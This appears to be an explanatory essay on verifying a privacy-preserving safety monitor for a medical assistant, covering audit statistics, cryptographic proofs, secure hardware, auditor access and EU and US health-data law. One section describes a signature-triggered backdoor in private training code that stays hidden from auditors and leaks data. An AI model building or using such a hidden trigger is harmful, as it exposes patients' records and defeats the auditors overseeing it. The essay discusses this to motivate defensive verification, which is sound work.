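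Auditors can also raise false alarms. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many audits try several thresholds for deciding that a planted record is present, then report whichever gives the highest ε. This overstates the leakage. The audits they re-analysed contradicted correct privacy claims up to four times as often as their stated confidence level implied, so at 95% confidence an auditor might wrongly accuse up to 20% of sound systems instead of 5%. Valid methods gave lower bounds on ε that were 5% to 93% smaller. The simplest correction is to choose the threshold on one half of the trials and measure ε on the other half. Choi and colleagues also chose the best threshold at each ε, so their figures may be too high.

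### Proving what the aggregator did

Passing all these tests wouldn't show that the aggregator is honest. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that someone can hide a back door in any differentially private training method. The altered program behaves normally unless its input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Given that signature, it outputs the private data. An auditor without the key could test the program for years without triggering the back door. A dishonest aggregator could use the same method to return St Mary's exact vote whenever a conversation contained the right signature.

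The auditor therefore needs evidence about the computation itself. A zero-knowledge proof can provide it by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Differential privacy makes this difficult because an aggregator that chooses the noise can cheat, but revealing the noise would let the auditor subtract it. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) solves this problem for sums by building the noise from coin flips. The aggregator commits to a series of secret flips, and a public random process then determines which ones to reverse. The aggregator can't predict the final flips, and the auditor can check the announced total against the combined commitments without seeing the flips.

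This would suit the private failure rate well, since noise with a standard deviation of 14 needs only 800 flips. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 needs 6,400 flips for each vote count. PATE would also need a proof that the aggregator picked the higher noisy count, without revealing either count.

Proving that a whole training run was private takes longer, but the time required is falling. Bell and colleagues designed a training method whose privacy can be checked with less work than the training itself takes. For a simple classifier on data the size of MNIST, the check took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the previous approach. The method works only for some models, including logistic regression but not deep neural networks.

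PATE has an advantage here because its privacy guarantee holds regardless of how the teachers learned. The hospitals would only have to prove that each of them cast one vote per conversation, and that the aggregator added the right noise, released only the label, and gave no more than the agreed number of answers. These proofs wouldn't reveal whether the hospitals have patients in common.

They also wouldn't show that the votes came from teachers trained on real records. A hospital could vote at random and the privacy proof would still be valid. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) offers a way to check training. The model's owner commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on those data produced those weights, and later proves that its answers to an auditor's questions about them are correct. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training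 as far harder than proofs of a model's answers, because training takes many more steps and often involves randomness. Doing this for 250 teachers that can read patient conversations is probably impractical for now. Even a perfect proof would show only that a hospital used the data it committed to, not that the data were accurate.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement identifying the program, a process called attestation. *Laminator* (2024) applies attestation to claims about machine-learning models. Each hospital could check the signature before sending its vote, and the aggregator's operator would have no ordinary way to read the votes or change the noise. However, the hospitals would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

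### Giving some auditors more access

Proofs can show that everyone followed the rules, but not why the label on the racing-heart conversation was wrong. To find that out, someone has to look at the votes. The hospitals could give different people different levels of access.

| Who | What they can see | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The monitor, its training labels, the worst-case ε and the noisy failure rates | How the monitor performs on public tests |
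| A vetted auditor in a secure environment | Vote counts, each hospital's votes, and the aggregator's code and logs | Whether noise, a faulty teacher or a mistaken majority caused a wrong label |
| A hospital's own clinicians | That hospital's records and its teacher's votes | Which cases led to the vote |

In the racing-heart example, the vetted auditor would see that the vote was 240 to 10 and could ask the ten hospitals to check their records. As with incident reports, the published ε wouldn't cover this access, so the hospitals would have to rely on vetting, contracts and logs. Anything the auditor wanted to publish would need added noise, or at least a check by someone else, before it left the secure environment.

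England's OpenSAFELY, set up in 2020 by a team led from the University of Oxford, shows that controlled access can work on a large scale. Researchers cannot browse the records. They write their code using dummy data, and OpenSAFELY runs it on the general-practice records of tens of millions of people, in the data centres that already hold them. Trained staff check the results before releasing them, and the public can see what code ran. OpenSAFELY relies mainly on controlled access and these human checks, not on differential privacy. An auditor could use a similar system to count the "safe" labels that more than ten hospitals voted against.

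In Anthropic's Clio pilot, three outside teams also had limited access, but they weren't auditing a safety monitor. No outside auditor appears to have examined the votes behind a PATE model in a published pilot.

### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so it probably covers at least some versions of the assistant. The public bodies that enforce the Act, called market surveillance authorities, can demand full access to the data that a provider used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. This right doesn't by itself give them access to the hospitals' records of what happened to patients afterwards, and it doesn't extend to an auditor whom the overseer hires privately.

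Article 10(5) of the Act also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once the bias is corrected. Counting the monitor's misses separately by ethnic group might qualify if the monitor is part of a high-risk system. A general search for unsafe advice wouldn't qualify, because the rule covers only bias.

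The original rule also applies to providers and not to the hospitals that use a system. In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would extend the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk. This could help the hospitals, since they hold the sensitive data and PATE would let them keep it on site.

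Access to health records for other purposes falls under the European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025. Researchers and others can apply for a permit to use health data for approved purposes, which include testing and evaluating algorithms used in health care. Permit holders must work in a secure environment and can take out only results that don't identify anyone. Noisy labels and failure rates should be easier to approve than raw counts, although the regulation doesn't set a value of ε. Most of these rules apply only from March 2029.

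In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule allows hospitals to disclose patient records to a health oversight agency or its contractors, without asking each patient, for oversight authorised by law. A regulator with the right authority could therefore read the records behind a wrong label, but an auditor working for the assistant's developer would need the patients' authorisation or some other legal basis.
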